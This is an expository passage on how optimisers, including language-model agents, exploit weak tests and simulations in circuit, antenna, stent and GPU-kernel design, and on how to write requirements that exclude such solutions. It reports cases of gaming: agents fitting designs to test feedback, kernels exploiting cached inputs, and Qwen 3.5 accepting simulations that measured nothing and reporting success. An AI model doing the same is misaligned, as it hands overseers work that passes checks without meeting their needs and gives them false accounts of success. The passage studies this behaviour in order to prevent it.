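Formal verification replaces sampled inputs with a proof. To compare a new circuit to a reference, the tool gives both the same inputs and uses a solver to search for any input that makes their outputs differ. If the solver proves that none exists, the circuits agree on every input. For circuits with memory, the proof often covers only a limited number of clock cycles. *NotSoTiny* (2025), an RTL benchmark, uses this method to remove designs that pass only because the tests are incomplete.

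Li, Mandell and Pan cite an earlier study in which 44.2% of the model-written designs that passed RTLLM's tests failed formal verification. In *ChipArc*, Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues (2026) examined 448 designs that had passed the official tests of CVDP, an Nvidia benchmark, and found that 31 (7%) were wrong. They had reference designs for only 216 of the 448, so they may have missed other wrong designs. New tests that they built from the errors rejected 22 of the 31. The two studies used different tasks and methods, so neither figure is a general error rate.

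A wrong design that passes the tests may just contain an ordinary mistake. To show that optimisation exploits weak tests, someone would have to compare the share of wrong designs before and after a search for smaller circuit area. None of these studies made that comparison.

There are some hints that language models fit their circuits to the tests. In *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution*, Yu, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran an agent that passed every RTLLM task within two rounds. The agent could read the simulator's error messages after each attempt, and Yu and colleagues warn that it may have fitted its designs to the tests. In one RTLLM task, the test bench requires a circuit that divides a clock's frequency by six, but the specification doesn't give that number, so a designer has to guess it or get it from the tests.

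Zhou and colleagues used RTLLM's own test benches as their correctness gate, and their search optimised the product of area, delay and power. In the 44 tasks where they could compare it to three older methods, it reduced this product to 35% of the reference value on average (a geometric mean). For the three designs whose tests killed no mutants, the reductions were much larger:

| Design | Product of area, delay and power, relative to the reference | Best older method |
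|---|---|---|
| 8-bit adder | 1.4% | 115% |
| Edge detector | 8.6% | 90% |
| Square-wave generator | 10.8% | 95% |

To reach 1.4%, the adder would need about a quarter each of the reference's area, delay and power. That is hard to believe for such a simple circuit. A design that omits part of the addition would explain it, but so could a measurement error. Zhou and colleagues report that their timing tool gave a delay of zero for a few designs, which distorts the product. Other designs also had very low values, including 1.1% for a small control circuit. An 8-bit adder with a carry input has only 131,072 possible inputs, so anyone with the winning code could test them all to find out whether it adds correctly.

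Bhadra's results from language models look quite different. Seven models each wrote one design for each of his 60 tasks, without seeing a score, and 235 designs passed. In 60% of these, the combined measure q was almost exactly 1, the same as for the reference. So there is little sign that models leave out functions when nothing rewards them for it.

### Agents that wrote the hardware, its tests and its reviews

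Bhadra's audit covered small exercises, but *From FIPS to FPGA with LLM Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines a complete product, a card that stores secret keys and runs two new cryptographic standards, one for key exchange and one for digital signatures. One engineer directed language-model agents as they adapted an earlier design to a faster FPGA card. The agents also wrote the tests and reviewed each other's work. Of the 285 official test cases, the finished card's interface could handle 85, and the card passed all of those.

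The agents had used mutation testing themselves, planting faults in their own code and improving each test until it caught all of them. One group of tests caught all 402 of its faults. This shows that the tests can fail when the code is faulty, but the agents had chosen the faults. Park and colleagues therefore had a synthesis tool choose new ones by changing one random bit of the netlist at a time, in three parts of the circuit. The existing tests caught 303 of these 399 faults, or 76%.

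Of the 96 survivors, 19 were provably equivalent to the original, 22 provably behaved differently, and the tool could not classify the other 55. The tests therefore caught between 80% and 93% of the faults that changed the circuit's behaviour.

The survivors revealed specific gaps in the tests. The decapsulation module recovers a shared key from an encrypted message, and it must return a random-looking answer if the message is invalid. None of the measured tests for this module sent it an invalid message. If they had been the only check in a search for a circuit with a smaller area, the optimiser could have removed this safeguard without failing a test.

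Guided by the surviving mutants, one agent then wrote five new tests in under two hours. It took the expected answers from the published standards and official test data rather than from a simulation of the circuit, which would have repeated the circuit's mistakes. Park and colleagues tried the new tests on 50 fresh mutants per module.

| Mutants killed | Arithmetic transform | Signature verifier | Decapsulation | All three |
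|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tests, first 399 mutants | 92% | 67% | 53% | 76% |
| Existing tests, 150 fresh mutants | 88% | 76% | 48% | 71% |
| Existing and new tests, same 150 | 88% | 82% | 74% | 81% |

The gain for decapsulation, from 48% to 74%, is large but slightly overstated, because some of the new tests check registers inside the module. If only faults visible at the module's outputs are counted, the new tests killed 10 more mutants instead of 13, which gives 68%. The agent also knew the random seed for the fresh mutants, although its log shows that it generated them only after finishing the tests.

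All the new tests passed on the real design, so they revealed gaps in the earlier tests but no new bugs. Park and colleagues point out that a changed bit does not closely resemble a missing function. When an optimiser is rewarded for small area, the faults it introduces are mostly missing functions, so these kill rates may not predict how well the tests would catch them.

### Reviews and formal checks

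The earlier design had four flaws that did not affect the answers such tests compare. Its signature verifier lacked two checks that only malformed signatures would trigger. In the part that protects the keys, two units could use the same hashing circuit at once, and the host computer could choose a number that the device should have chosen itself. Either of these last two flaws let a hostile host recover a secret key while every output stayed correct.

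Park and colleagues tested whether a language model could find these flaws by reading the code. When they told it which part to review, it found every known flaw in that part in all 54 sessions. When they gave it the whole design and a plain request, it always found both key-protection flaws, but it found one verifier flaw in only three of six sessions and the other in only one. The same model had discovered all four flaws during the original project, so the experiment cannot show what kinds of flaw it tends to miss.

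Park and colleagues then planted eight new flaws, each a random edit to one line, and again told the model where to look. The model found the verifier flaws in all 20 sessions but the key-protection flaws in only 3 of 20. The formal checks flagged every planted key-protection flaw, but this was guaranteed because the researchers had kept a flaw of this type only if a formal check flagged it. They had also added one of the checks for this experiment. The experiment still shows that the model's reviews missed most of a set of flaws that a formal check can catch.

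The formal check on the earlier design is better evidence, because nobody had planted that flaw. The tool showed that the two units could both hold the hashing circuit in the third clock cycle after a reset, and a simulation of the full core confirmed it. The tool proved that this can never happen in the new design. When Park and colleagues removed the condition that stops the units from holding the circuit at the same time, the proof failed, as it should. An agent had written the property, which requires only that the hashing circuit never have two users at once. A design that leaked keys in some other way would still satisfy it.

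## A satellite antenna and a stent that were checked outside the optimisation model

In March 2006 NASA launched three small satellites, each with an antenna that an evolutionary algorithm had designed. Engineers had scored the candidates in simulation and then measured the winner in a test chamber. Twenty years later, a German group had a language model redesign a stent, the small tubular scaffold that holds a narrowed blood vessel open, and checked one of the designs in a more complete simulation. Both groups allowed for errors in their evaluators, but each still ended up with a design that did badly on something its specification had left out.

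### What the antenna had to do

The satellites belonged to NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission, which measured the effects of solar activity on the Earth's magnetic surroundings. Each weighed about 25 kg and had one antenna on top and one underneath. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, list the main requirements:

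| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Gain from 40° to 80° off the vertical, all the way round | at least 0 dBic |
| VSWR when transmitting (8,470 MHz) | below 1.2 |
| VSWR when receiving (7,209 MHz) | below 1.5 |
| Height and diameter | below 15.24 cm each |
| Mass | below 165 g |

Gain measures how strongly an antenna radiates in a given direction. An ideal antenna that radiates circularly polarised waves equally in all directions has a gain of 0 dBic, and each increase of 10 decibels means ten times the power in that direction. The VSWR (voltage standing wave ratio) measures how well the antenna matches its cable. At a VSWR of v, the antenna reflects a fraction ((v − 1)/(v + 1))² of the power, which is 0.8% at 1.2 and 4% at 1.5.

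NASA had also hired a contractor, who designed a helical antenna by conventional methods. The helix did not strictly meet the gain requirement in the table, but the mission managers accepted it because they cared more about a second list of "desired" gains, which rose to 4 dBic at 90° off the vertical. The written requirement was therefore not quite what the managers wanted, and a contractor can discover that by talking to them.

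### Two algorithms with different scores

Lohn and colleagues used two evolutionary algorithms. Both designed a single bent wire arm and completed the antenna with three rotated copies. The first represented each arm as a small program whose commands added a piece of wire or turned the direction of the next piece, and these arms could branch. The second represented an arm without branches by the coordinates of its bends, using 12 numbers for four segments.

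The first algorithm minimised

F = V · G · N.

V is the product of the two VSWR values, with an extra penalty above 1.15 for transmitting and 1.25 for receiving, and no reward for going below 1.1. The other two factors come from the gain g, which the simulation sampled every 5 degrees from 40° to 90° off the vertical and all the way round:

G = 1 + 0.1 · Σ max(0, 0.5 − g),

N = 1 + 0.1 · (number of sampled directions with g below 0.01 dBic).

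Each factor has a lowest possible value. Once the gain exceeds 0.5 dBic everywhere, further gain does not improve the score, so an antenna cannot make up for a poor match with very high gain. In Bhadra's combined score for circuits, by contrast, a tiny area could make up for a long delay.

The second algorithm added up the squared shortfalls in gain below 3 dBic at both frequencies and ignored the VSWR. This left the impedance match as an unstated constraint, which a good gain pattern does not guarantee. The omission seems to have done no harm, as *Human-competitive evolved antennas* (Lohn, Hornby and Linden, 2008) reports that the best antennas from the two algorithms performed very similarly when built. Neither formula limited the mass, but a metre of such wire weighs only a few grams.

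### Allowing for errors before the search

The engineers knew of three ways in which the simulation could mislead them, and they dealt with each separately.

The simulation could be slightly wrong about the gain. The first algorithm therefore aimed for 0.5 dBic when the requirement was 0.

A real antenna never has exactly the specified shape, so the first algorithm scored each design several times, with small random changes to the joint angles and wire thickness, and kept the worst score. Scoring a circuit by the worst of four chips, or a gripper by its eroded and dilated copies, uses the same idea. The antennas also tended to work over a wider range of frequencies, which was an unplanned benefit of this scoring method.

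The third problem was the satellite, which is 13 to 15 wavelengths across and slow to simulate. During the search, the simulation replaced it with an infinite flat sheet of metal. The engineers then simulated the best designs again on a finite sheet with the size and shape of the satellite's top.

Lohn and colleagues built the winning antennas and measured them in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves. The gain of the best branching antenna met the requirement, but its VSWR was slightly above the limit. They attributed this to a mismatch in the test equipment, predicted that proper matching would bring the VSWR within the limit, and called the antenna "100% compliant". The measurements had not shown that the VSWR complied, but the prediction was reasonable because the problem is common and usually easy to fix.

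Linden, Hornby and colleagues took a further precaution with an antenna they evolved for a later communications satellite. Before building it, they analysed and adjusted the winning design in a second, more accurate simulator. Measurements of the built antenna largely agreed with the simulation.

### A new orbit during flight testing

The first ST5 antenna was already undergoing flight-qualification tests when the mission changed. *Space Technology 5* (Carlisle, Webb and Slavin, 2004) explains that the satellites were supposed to share a rocket with a larger payload to a geosynchronous transfer orbit. No such launch was available in time, so NASA chose a small dedicated rocket, the Pegasus XL, which could take them only to a polar orbit between 300 and 4,500 km high.

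The new orbit added a requirement of at least −5 dBic from 0° to 40° off the vertical. That is only about a third of the ideal antenna's strength, but the four-arm antenna could not provide it. The waves from its four identical arms cancel directly overhead, and the vertical parts of the wire radiate nothing along their own axis. The chamber measurements had already shown the gain falling steeply within 20° of the vertical. Lohn and colleagues had considered this acceptable because the mission did not then need coverage at those angles.

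In Zave and Jackson's terms, the original orbit was one of the assumptions in K. After the orbit changed, the antenna still met its specification, but meeting it no longer ensured contact with the ground. The search had not exploited anything, because the engineers had chosen the four identical arms. That choice gave every design the algorithms could produce the same dead spot overhead, so a new score alone would not have helped.

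The engineers switched to a single arm and stopped using branches, which had proved hard to build accurately. In the new score, they set a target of 2 dBic at every angle from 0° to 80°, far above the −5 dBic required near the vertical, and tripled the penalty for each decibel below 0. Because the satellites spin, they also penalised gain that varied from one side to another.

Within a month of the change, the team had evolved, built and tested two new antennas. *Evolutionary design of a single-wire circularly-polarized X-band antenna* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2005) reports acceptable performance from both. NASA approved one, and three copies flew from 22 March to 30 June 2006. The team could work this quickly partly because it already had the software, the simulator and a test chamber, and had been told exactly which requirement was new.

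Linden and colleagues also measured pairs of antennas on a model of the satellite. Efficiency was 38% with two helices, 80% with one helix and one evolved antenna, and 93% with two evolved antennas. The satellites apparently flew with one of each, so the 80% figure applies to them. The comparison may favour the evolved antennas, because the contractor had designed the helix for the original orbit. In 2008 the team called the first evolved antennas comparable to the helix, but Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011) write in *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* that they outperformed it.

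### A stent with 1,650 adjustable values

Stent designers depend more on simulation than antenna designers do, because a short test in a chamber cannot show how a stent will behave in an artery. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) asked the language model GPT-6 Astra to improve a magnesium stent. The stent consists of five rings of zigzag struts. Doctors crimp it onto a balloon, move it to the narrowed part of the artery and inflate the balloon, which bends the struts open at 60 curved tips called crowns. Magnesium alloys dissolve in the body over time, but they tolerate less stretching than the alloys used in permanent stents, so damage begins in the crowns.

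The model could change about 1,650 values of the stent's geometry and had 15 simulations of about two hours each, including one of the original design. It read the full results, wrote its own code to analyse them and submitted up to three new designs at a time. Most designs used only two or three crown shapes, each repeated around the stent, so the model did not adjust the 1,650 values independently.

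The objective was the 90th percentile of the strains in the 60 crowns. Strain is the amount of stretching relative to the original length, and the simulation counted only the permanent part. The best design lowered the objective by 32%, from 0.1604 to 0.1085, within these limits:

| Quantity | Original | Limit | Best design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner diameter after expansion | 21.259 mm | at least 21.249 mm | 21.252 mm |
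| Shortening during expansion | 1.331 mm | at most 1.361 mm | 1.202 mm |
| Metal volume | 229.19 mm³ | at most 229.19 mm³ | 228.55 mm³ |
| Length as cut | 38.74 mm | at most 41 mm | 39.13 mm |

The best design has almost no margin on diameter or volume. Its diameter is 0.007 mm smaller than the original's, and the limit was 0.010 mm. Starostina and colleagues allowed that tolerance to cover noise in the simulation, but an optimiser uses a tolerance as extra room. The difference is far too small to matter to a patient, but the same behaviour would matter with a tolerance of half a millimetre.

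### Loopholes closed in advance

Two of the limits show how the wording of a requirement can prevent gaming. Manufacturers could state shortening as a percentage of length, but then a stent could score better just by being longer. The original stent shortens by 1.33 mm, or 3.4%, while a 41 mm stent that shortened by the same amount would score 3.2%. In early trials, two of three proposals from the model did lengthen the stent, so the researchers set the limit in millimetres. They also counted a design that failed to build, mesh or solve as a used simulation with a bad score, so that crashing the software gave no advantage.

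The objective had a gap, because a 90th percentile does not depend on how strained the worst six crowns are. Starostina and colleagues therefore checked the most strained crown and the most strained single element. The strain in each had also fallen by 32%.

One fault in the simulation did lead to a bad design. Three fixed points keep the simulated stent from sliding, and they put artificial load on the six nearest crowns. In a separate trial, the researchers removed the physics from the prompt and gave the model only the numbers. The model moved a link away from one of those crowns, which avoided the artificial load. The objective did not improve, and the stent shortened by 66% more. With the physics back in the prompt, the model proposed sensible changes to the struts.

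For comparison, the researchers ran Tosca, an industrial program that reshapes a part by moving points on its surface. Starting from the original design, it lowered the objective by 10% in 15 simulations, and then the result drifted. Tosca was minimising a slightly different quantity, the peak stress on the surfaces it could move, which it cut by 39%. Strain built up in small patches that it had to leave fixed and that its target did not include. The most strained element there reached 2.7 times the largest strain in the material data. The simulation holds stress constant beyond the range of that data, so a stress target would not have reflected the extra strain even if it had included those patches.

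This doesn't show that Tosca is a poor tool, because it did not receive the limits on diameter or shortening. Starostina and colleagues say an expert with a different set-up might well succeed. However, two set-ups closer to the real objective failed to improve on the original. Tosca worked well when it started from an early design by the language model, and ended 20% below the original.

### Rebuilding the same design

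Each new stent design gets a new geometry file and a new mesh, which changes its score slightly. To measure this, the researchers rebuilt four designs with struts a thousandth of a millimetre thinner. All four scores got worse, by 0.0008 to 0.0031, although the thinner struts should have improved them very slightly. The four were among the best of many candidates, so some of their original advantage was probably luck, which is consistent with Smith and Winkler's argument.

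The researchers took 0.004 as the smallest difference that matters, and the 32% gain is about 13 times that. When the best design was rebuilt, it scored 0.1088 instead of 0.1085 and still met every limit. This was partly luck, because rebuilding typically shifts the inner diameter by 0.005 mm and the design had only 0.003 mm to spare.

Other designs from the same study lost more when somebody checked them on a different mesh or in a different model:

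| Design | Check | Gain in the original model | Gain in the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stent, best design by GPT-6 Astra | New geometry file and mesh | 32% | 32% |
| Stent, earlier design by GPT-6 Astra | Full deployment, different alloy | 25% | 14% |
| Stent, Tosca's changes to an early design by GPT-6 Astra | New geometry file and mesh | 14% | 12% |
| Plate with a hole, Tosca | Mesh six times finer at the hole | 41% | 36% |
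| Single crown, a classical optimiser | Mesh 1.5 times finer | 4.8% | 0.4% |
| Single crown, GPT-6 Astra | Mesh 1.5 times finer | 19.3% | 20.8% |

The plate is an example supplied with Tosca, and the aim is to lower the peak stress at the hole. Tosca's coarse mesh has 16 elements along a quarter of the edge. The winning shape had a sharp step that those elements were too large to resolve, so part of the improvement existed only on that mesh. A check does not always reduce the gain. When the crown designs were checked, the classical optimiser's small gain almost vanished, but GPT-6 Astra's larger gain rose slightly.

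A finer mesh can reveal only errors that come from the mesh. The simulation still uses the same loads and material, so refining the mesh could not reveal a missing step in the stent's deployment.

### Why 25% and 14% measure different things

The simulation used in the search started with the stent as cut and expanded it with a rigid cylinder, leaving out crimping to save time. Dirk Steglich, who had earlier built a model of the full deployment with a colleague, ran the original stent and one of GPT-6 Astra's earlier designs through crimping, release and expansion. GPT-6 Astra was never shown this simulation. Its design had scored 25% better than the original in the search simulation. After the full simulated deployment, the design's strain at the same percentile was 14% lower than the original's.

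The two simulations differ in the alloy, in how the material responds to reversed loads, and in the steps they cover, so the drop of 11 percentage points does not prove that this much of the gain was false. The percentage can shrink because another step adds strain to both designs. For example, if the search model gives strains of 0.16 and 0.12, the improvement is 25%. If crimping then adds 0.12 to each, the totals are 0.28 and 0.24, and the improvement is 14%, even though the search model was right about the expansion.

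Those numbers are only an illustration. In the real comparison, the new design also had about 12% less strain after crimping and release alone. Separating the causes would require running the full deployment with the first alloy, or the expansion alone with the second. It would also be wrong to compare the 14% with the headline 32%, because the design with the 32% gain has never been run through the full model.

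Stretching damages the metal by making tiny holes grow in it. In the full model, these holes took up 1.2% of the volume at the worst spot in the new design, compared to 3.4% in the original. However, the share of the metal in which holes had begun to join up rose from 7.0% to 8.6%. The objective rewarded lower peaks, and the new design achieved them by spreading strain over more metal.

Crimping revealed problems that the search could not have detected. The new design needed about 16% more force, and facing crowns touched when it was fully crimped. The geometry rules require a gap of 0.5 mm between facing crowns without links, but only in the stent as cut. A requirement that covers the missing step would be:

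"When crimped to an outer diameter of 10 mm, the stent shall have no crowns in contact, and the crimping force shall not exceed that of the original design."

Adding this to the search would mean simulating the crimping of every candidate. Simulating the full deployment took 17 hours for the original design and 39 for the new one, so the researchers could instead keep the fast model for most candidates and simulate crimping only for a few finalists.

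### A simulation that measures the wrong thing

People wrote and checked the simulation set-up for the stent, and the language model could change only the design. Starostina and colleagues instead had six models write the whole study, including the material, load, objective and limits, in 20 sessions on a simpler problem, a metal bar under tension. The best design was already known to be a bar of uniform width.

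Together, five of the models produced a valid study in 10 of their 11 sessions, and nine of those ten found the best design. The sixth, Qwen 3.5, produced a valid study in one of its nine sessions. In five sessions it never got the first simulation to run, although in three of these the researchers had not yet fixed the way error messages reached the model. In the remaining three sessions it accepted a simulation that ran but measured something else, and reported success. One simulation used an elastic material that could not deform permanently, one had a pulling force of zero, and one recorded no strain.

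These last errors resemble the one in Feldt's aircraft brake simulation, where the force overflowed and was recorded as zero, which earned a perfect score. If the goal is low strain and the simulation records none, every bar gets a perfect score too. Starostina and colleagues conclude that weaker language models accept wrong set-ups, but their evidence is three sessions with one model. Those sessions are still a good reason to test a set-up on a problem with a known answer before using it to choose designs.

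### What remains untested

The antenna search allowed for manufacturing errors in every score, and engineers then measured real antennas. The stent work included neither step. Its simulation assumes that the cutter follows the drawing exactly, yet some of the final corrections added only 0.01 to 0.02 mm of metal. These corrections changed the score by less than the noise of a rebuild, so a manufacturer could probably leave them out. Cutting errors that make the struts thinner or wider could matter more, because the best design has little margin on diameter.

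Nobody built a stent for the study. Both simulations leave out the artery, and the language model wrote in its final report that its results did not validate the stent against fracture, fatigue or clinical use. Physical tests are feasible, since other researchers have tested a shape-optimised magnesium stent in the laboratory and in living tissue. GPT-6 Astra had only two runs on the stent, so it is unclear how much the gain would vary between runs. The original stent was an open research design, and a commercial one might leave less room for improvement.

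Three months of successful operation show that the satellites could communicate, but each apparently also carried a helical antenna. The chamber measurements are therefore better evidence about the evolved antenna than the flight is.

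## What the cases share, and how to write requirements that exclude such solutions

Each design in this table scored well with its evaluator but lacked something that a later user would need.

| Case | Written requirement | Unsaid requirement | What the optimiser used | Sentence or test that excludes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved tone detector | Different outputs for 1 kHz and 10 kHz | The same behaviour on other chips and at other temperatures | Analogue properties of one chip near 31 °C | Score each circuit by its worst result on several chips, hot and cold |
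| Evolved oscillator | A steady output near 25 kHz | The circuit generates the signal itself | Radio waves, apparently from nearby computers | Run it on a battery in a closed metal box |
| Checkerboard structure | The most stiffness from a set amount of material | None, because the simulation miscalculated stiffness | Four-node elements that join cells at a corner | Simulate it again with eight-node elements |
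| Daedalus aerofoil | The least drag at one lift coefficient | Low drag at nearby lift coefficients | A bump that fits one position of the air bubble | Limit the drag over the whole range and check between the sampled points |
| GPU kernel for d tables | Speed on three configurations, all with d = 2 | Speed at other values of d | Separate fast code for d = 2 | "For every d from 2 to 8, the kernel shall run at least as fast as the supplied kernel" |
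| GPU kernel with a cache | Correct output in the shortest time | A fresh calculation for each new input | Identical inputs in every timed run | Change the input data before each timed run |
| Digital filter | At least 30% less area | No loss of timing margin | 1.555 nanoseconds of timing margin | "The delay shall not exceed the reference design's" |
| ST5 antenna | Gain from 40° to 80° off the vertical | Gain overhead, once the orbit had changed | Nothing, because the engineers chose the four identical arms | "The gain shall be at least −5 dBic from 0° to 40°" |
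| Magnesium stent | Less strain after expansion | No extra force or contact during crimping | Crown shapes that take about 16% more force to crimp | Limit the crimping force and forbid contact between crowns |

The cases need different remedies. Only the checkerboard case has a wrong physical model, so the engineer has to correct the simulation instead of adding a requirement. For the cached kernel, the engineer has to change the timing procedure.

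Two of the nine cases are doubtful examples of gaming, because the antenna suited the orbit NASA had planned and the tone detector did what Thompson wanted.

A requirement affects what the search finds only if the evaluator measures it. One GPU task description required kernels to work for general parameter values, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's winning kernel gave wrong answers in a number system that the search never tried. A requirement that isn't measured can still be used to reject a bad design at the end, but by then the search has used up its budget.

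### Purpose and assumptions

The first step in drafting a requirement is to state its purpose without naming a solution. The International Council on Systems Engineering's *Guide to Writing Requirements* (2023) tells writers to ask "for what purpose?" whenever a requirement prescribes a solution. In one example, it replaces a requirement for traffic lights at an intersection with requirements for a signal that lets pedestrians cross and a limit on how long vehicles wait, so the designer can choose the equipment.

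The summary sheet for INCOSE's *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023) advises against putting the purpose in the requirement sentence. It belongs in a separate note. An evaluator cannot score a purpose, but engineers need it to judge whether a strange winning design is any good. A language model can also read the note. The model that redesigned the stent proposed sensible changes to the struts when its prompt explained the physics, and a useless change when it did not.

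The next step is to list the domain assumptions (K in Zave and Jackson's notation) and decide what to do with each. The engineer can turn an assumption into a constraint, test the design under conditions where the assumption might not hold, or accept the risk. The antenna team did all three. It scored every design with small errors in its shape, checked the assumption of an infinite metal sheet with a later simulation, and in effect accepted the risk that the orbit might change.

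Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018), in *Contracts for System Design*, describe a precise way to record such decisions. An assume-guarantee contract is a pair (A, G), where A lists the assumptions about a component's surroundings and G what the component must do when they hold. *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) compares these contracts to component datasheets. As *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) defines it, a valid implementation satisfies

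A ⇒ G,

which means that G holds whenever A does.

For the steel strut, A could be "the strut is at most 16 cm long, and the load is at most 10 kN along its axis", and G could be "the strut carries the load". Under that contract the original stress limit was adequate, apart from safety factors. The 1 m strut violates A, which a reader can see before anyone orders the steel.

The contract A ⇒ G is true whenever A is false, so it allows the component to do anything outside A. Narrowing the assumptions to make a requirement easier to meet therefore gives the optimiser more conditions it can ignore. The assumptions should also cover only what the design cannot influence. If A had included "the target files exist", the evolved program that deleted them would have satisfied its contract.

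Benveniste and colleagues write that incomplete descriptions of the conditions of use, such as those that omit failure rates or sources of interference, are a recurrent cause of costly rework between manufacturers and suppliers. Industrial partners in a European project praised contracts for improving requirements, but this is their opinion, not a measured reduction in failures.

### Ranges instead of single values

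The third step is to define the operating envelope by giving a range for every condition. INCOSE rejects a requirement for a pumping station to deliver 100 litres of water per second for 30 minutes, because nobody can achieve or measure an exact figure. The improved version requires 100 ± 10 litres per second for more than 30 minutes whenever the station is operating.

In its commentary, INCOSE asks whether 31 minutes would be enough, or whether the customer needs hours or days. This question matters more when an optimiser is minimising cost, since it would probably design a station that delivers 90 litres per second and overheats soon after the half hour. INCOSE suggests asking whether you would still buy the product if it performed slightly worse. For an optimised product, the engineer should ask this about the worst value in the range, because the design is likely to end up there. The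 stent search, for example, used most of its diameter tolerance.

Fixed sentence patterns make a missing condition easier to notice. Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues (2009), in *Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS)*, reduced natural-language requirements to five templates. The website of EARS18, a 2018 event on the method, illustrates them with engine controls:

| Pattern | Use | Example, shortened |
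|---|---|---|
| The … shall … | Always | The control system shall indicate the oil level |
| While … | During a state | While in icing conditions, it shall activate the anti-icing |
| When … | After an event | When the crew commands it, it shall dry crank the engine |
| Where … | If the product has a feature | Where it has overspeed protection, it shall test this before dispatch |
| If … then … | After something unwanted | If computed airspeed is unavailable, then it shall use modelled airspeed |

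For an optimised design, the "while" and "if" patterns are the most useful, because they make the writer think about states and faults that the evaluator may never simulate. Mavin and colleagues tried the templates on an airworthiness document for engine controls and found improvements over a conventional specification. That study compared documents and did not test whether the templates lead to fewer gamed designs.

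A well-formed requirement can also contain an unstated assumption. EARS18 combines two patterns in a requirement to enable the thrust reverser when the pilot commands it while the aircraft is on the ground. The Airbus at Warsaw had similar logic, but its reversers stayed locked because the system treated the aircraft as on the ground only when both main landing gears were compressed. Following INCOSE's rule that every term needs a definition would at least have shown reviewers that condition.

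### Dependencies and sacrifices

The fourth step is to state what the design must not change or rely on. INCOSE advises against the word "not" in its summary sheet, and requirements that use it are hard to test. For example, "The oscillator shall not depend on its surroundings" doesn't specify a test. The version with a battery and a closed metal box does, because it requires the oscillator to produce a signal when isolated from its surroundings. Requirements about what must not change are easier to write, since the engineer can list the parts, files and interfaces that the optimiser has to leave alone and compare them before and after the search.

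The fifth step is to set a limit on every quantity the optimiser could sacrifice. The existing part's datasheet is a good place to start, because it lists properties that somebody once cared about. If there is no better figure, the limit can be "no worse than the existing part". Such a limit would have protected the digital filter's timing margin.

Each quantity needs its own limit, because a combined score lets a large gain in one offset a loss in another, as happened with circuit area and delay.

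### A penalty too weak to work

The sixth step is to decide how strictly the search applies each limit. With a hard constraint, a design that breaks the limit cannot win. A penalty worsens the design's score for each unit of violation, so the design can still win if breaking the limit improves the rest of its score by more than the penalty.

The strut shows what happens when the charge is too low. Suppose the optimiser minimises

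score = mass + λ · max(0, 10 − P),

where mass is in kilograms, P is the collapse load in kilonewtons, and λ is the penalty for each missing kilonewton. The stress limit stays a hard constraint, so the thinnest allowed rod has an area of 40 mm². It weighs 0.31 kg and is 9.75 kN short. If λ is 0.12, it scores 0.31 + 0.12 × 9.75 = 1.48. The 252 mm² rod carries the load and scores its own mass, 1.98. The lower score wins, so the optimiser chooses the rod that collapses at 2.5% of the load. The thick rod wins only if λ is above about 0.17.

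A weak search can hide the mistake. With λ at 0.12, a gradient method that starts from a rod thicker than about 208 mm² ends at 252 mm², because slightly thinner rods score worse. If it starts below 208 mm², it ends at 40 mm². An engineer who tried only thick starting rods would believe the penalty works until somebody replaced the gradient method with a wider search.

Squaring the shortfall penalises large violations heavily but small ones hardly at all. With a penalty of 1 kg per squared kilonewton, the best rod collapses at about 9.95 kN. The design always ends up slightly below the limit, so the engineer has to set the target a little higher than the real requirement.

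Hard constraints are better than weighted penalties for safety limits because there is no weight to get wrong. But a search that discards every failing design has nothing to guide it until it finds one that passes, which may never happen.

### Guiding the search and accepting the design

One way around this is to search with one formula and accept designs by a separate rule. In *Search Hardness-Aware LLM-Based Problem Formulation for Expensive Simulation-Driven Design*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models turn plain-language requirements into the objective and constraints for five antennas.

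Each antenna had fixed acceptance criteria. Its response had to stay low in two frequency bands, stay high in the band between them, and dip to a distinct minimum in two others. A design that missed any of these criteria failed. The model was prompted to write graded measures for the search formula instead of copying in the pass-or-fail thresholds, so that missing a threshold by 1 decibel would score better than missing it by 10.

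The search then ranked designs by three rules:

- A design that meets the formula's constraints beats one that does not.
- If neither meets them, the one with the smaller total violation wins.
- If both meet them, the one with the better objective wins.

Under these rules, no gain in the objective can make up for a violation, and the search can still rank failing designs by how close they are to passing. Adding up violations in different units, such as kilonewtons and millimetres, again requires weights, but these affect only the order of the failing designs.

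Each search ran 100 initial simulations and could then run up to 200 more. The method found a passing antenna in all five tasks, after 10 to 90 of the additional simulations. Searches using two formulas written by human experts found none. The language model also wrote two formulas directly, one of which succeeded on two antennas and the other on none. In the full method, a second model call checked each formula for errors such as a constraint with the wrong sign, and all five searches failed without that check.

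These comparisons may partly reflect luck, because Li and colleagues report one result per antenna and formula. On one antenna, the method failed when they kept 3 or 10 candidate formulas at a time instead of 5. Separating the search formula from the acceptance criteria is useful even if the formulas are no better than an expert's, because a bad formula wastes simulations but cannot get a bad antenna accepted as long as the criteria stay fixed.

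The acceptance criteria apply to only 41 to 101 sampled frequencies per antenna, so an antenna with a narrow spike between two samples would pass, much as an aerofoil's drag can rise between the sampled Mach numbers.

### Restricting the design and revising the list

The seventh step restricts the design where nobody can check its behaviour. Many of the failures in earlier sections happened outside the range in which the evaluator was accurate. Feldt's brake controller produced forces too large for the computer to store. Tosca's stent had strains up to 2.7 times the largest in the material data. A constraint can keep the search inside the valid range:

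"The strain in each element shall be at most the largest strain in the material tests."

This may exclude some good designs, but the engineer can't use the simulation to identify them. If the excluded designs look promising, the engineer can pay for more material tests and raise the limit.

INCOSE accepts requirements that prescribe part of the solution if there is a reason for them, and an unreliable model is a good reason. For example, the conventional rules of digital design restrict designs to circuits that behave as the simulator predicts, whatever their stray capacitance.

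The last step is to run the optimiser early, inspect the extreme results and revise the list. For each limit that the winning design only just meets, the engineer should ask whether a product at that limit would be acceptable. It also helps to compare the winning design with the existing part on everything the specification leaves out. Early trials led Starostina and colleagues to reword their limit on the stent's shortening, and Drela found the constraints for his aerofoil in the same way.

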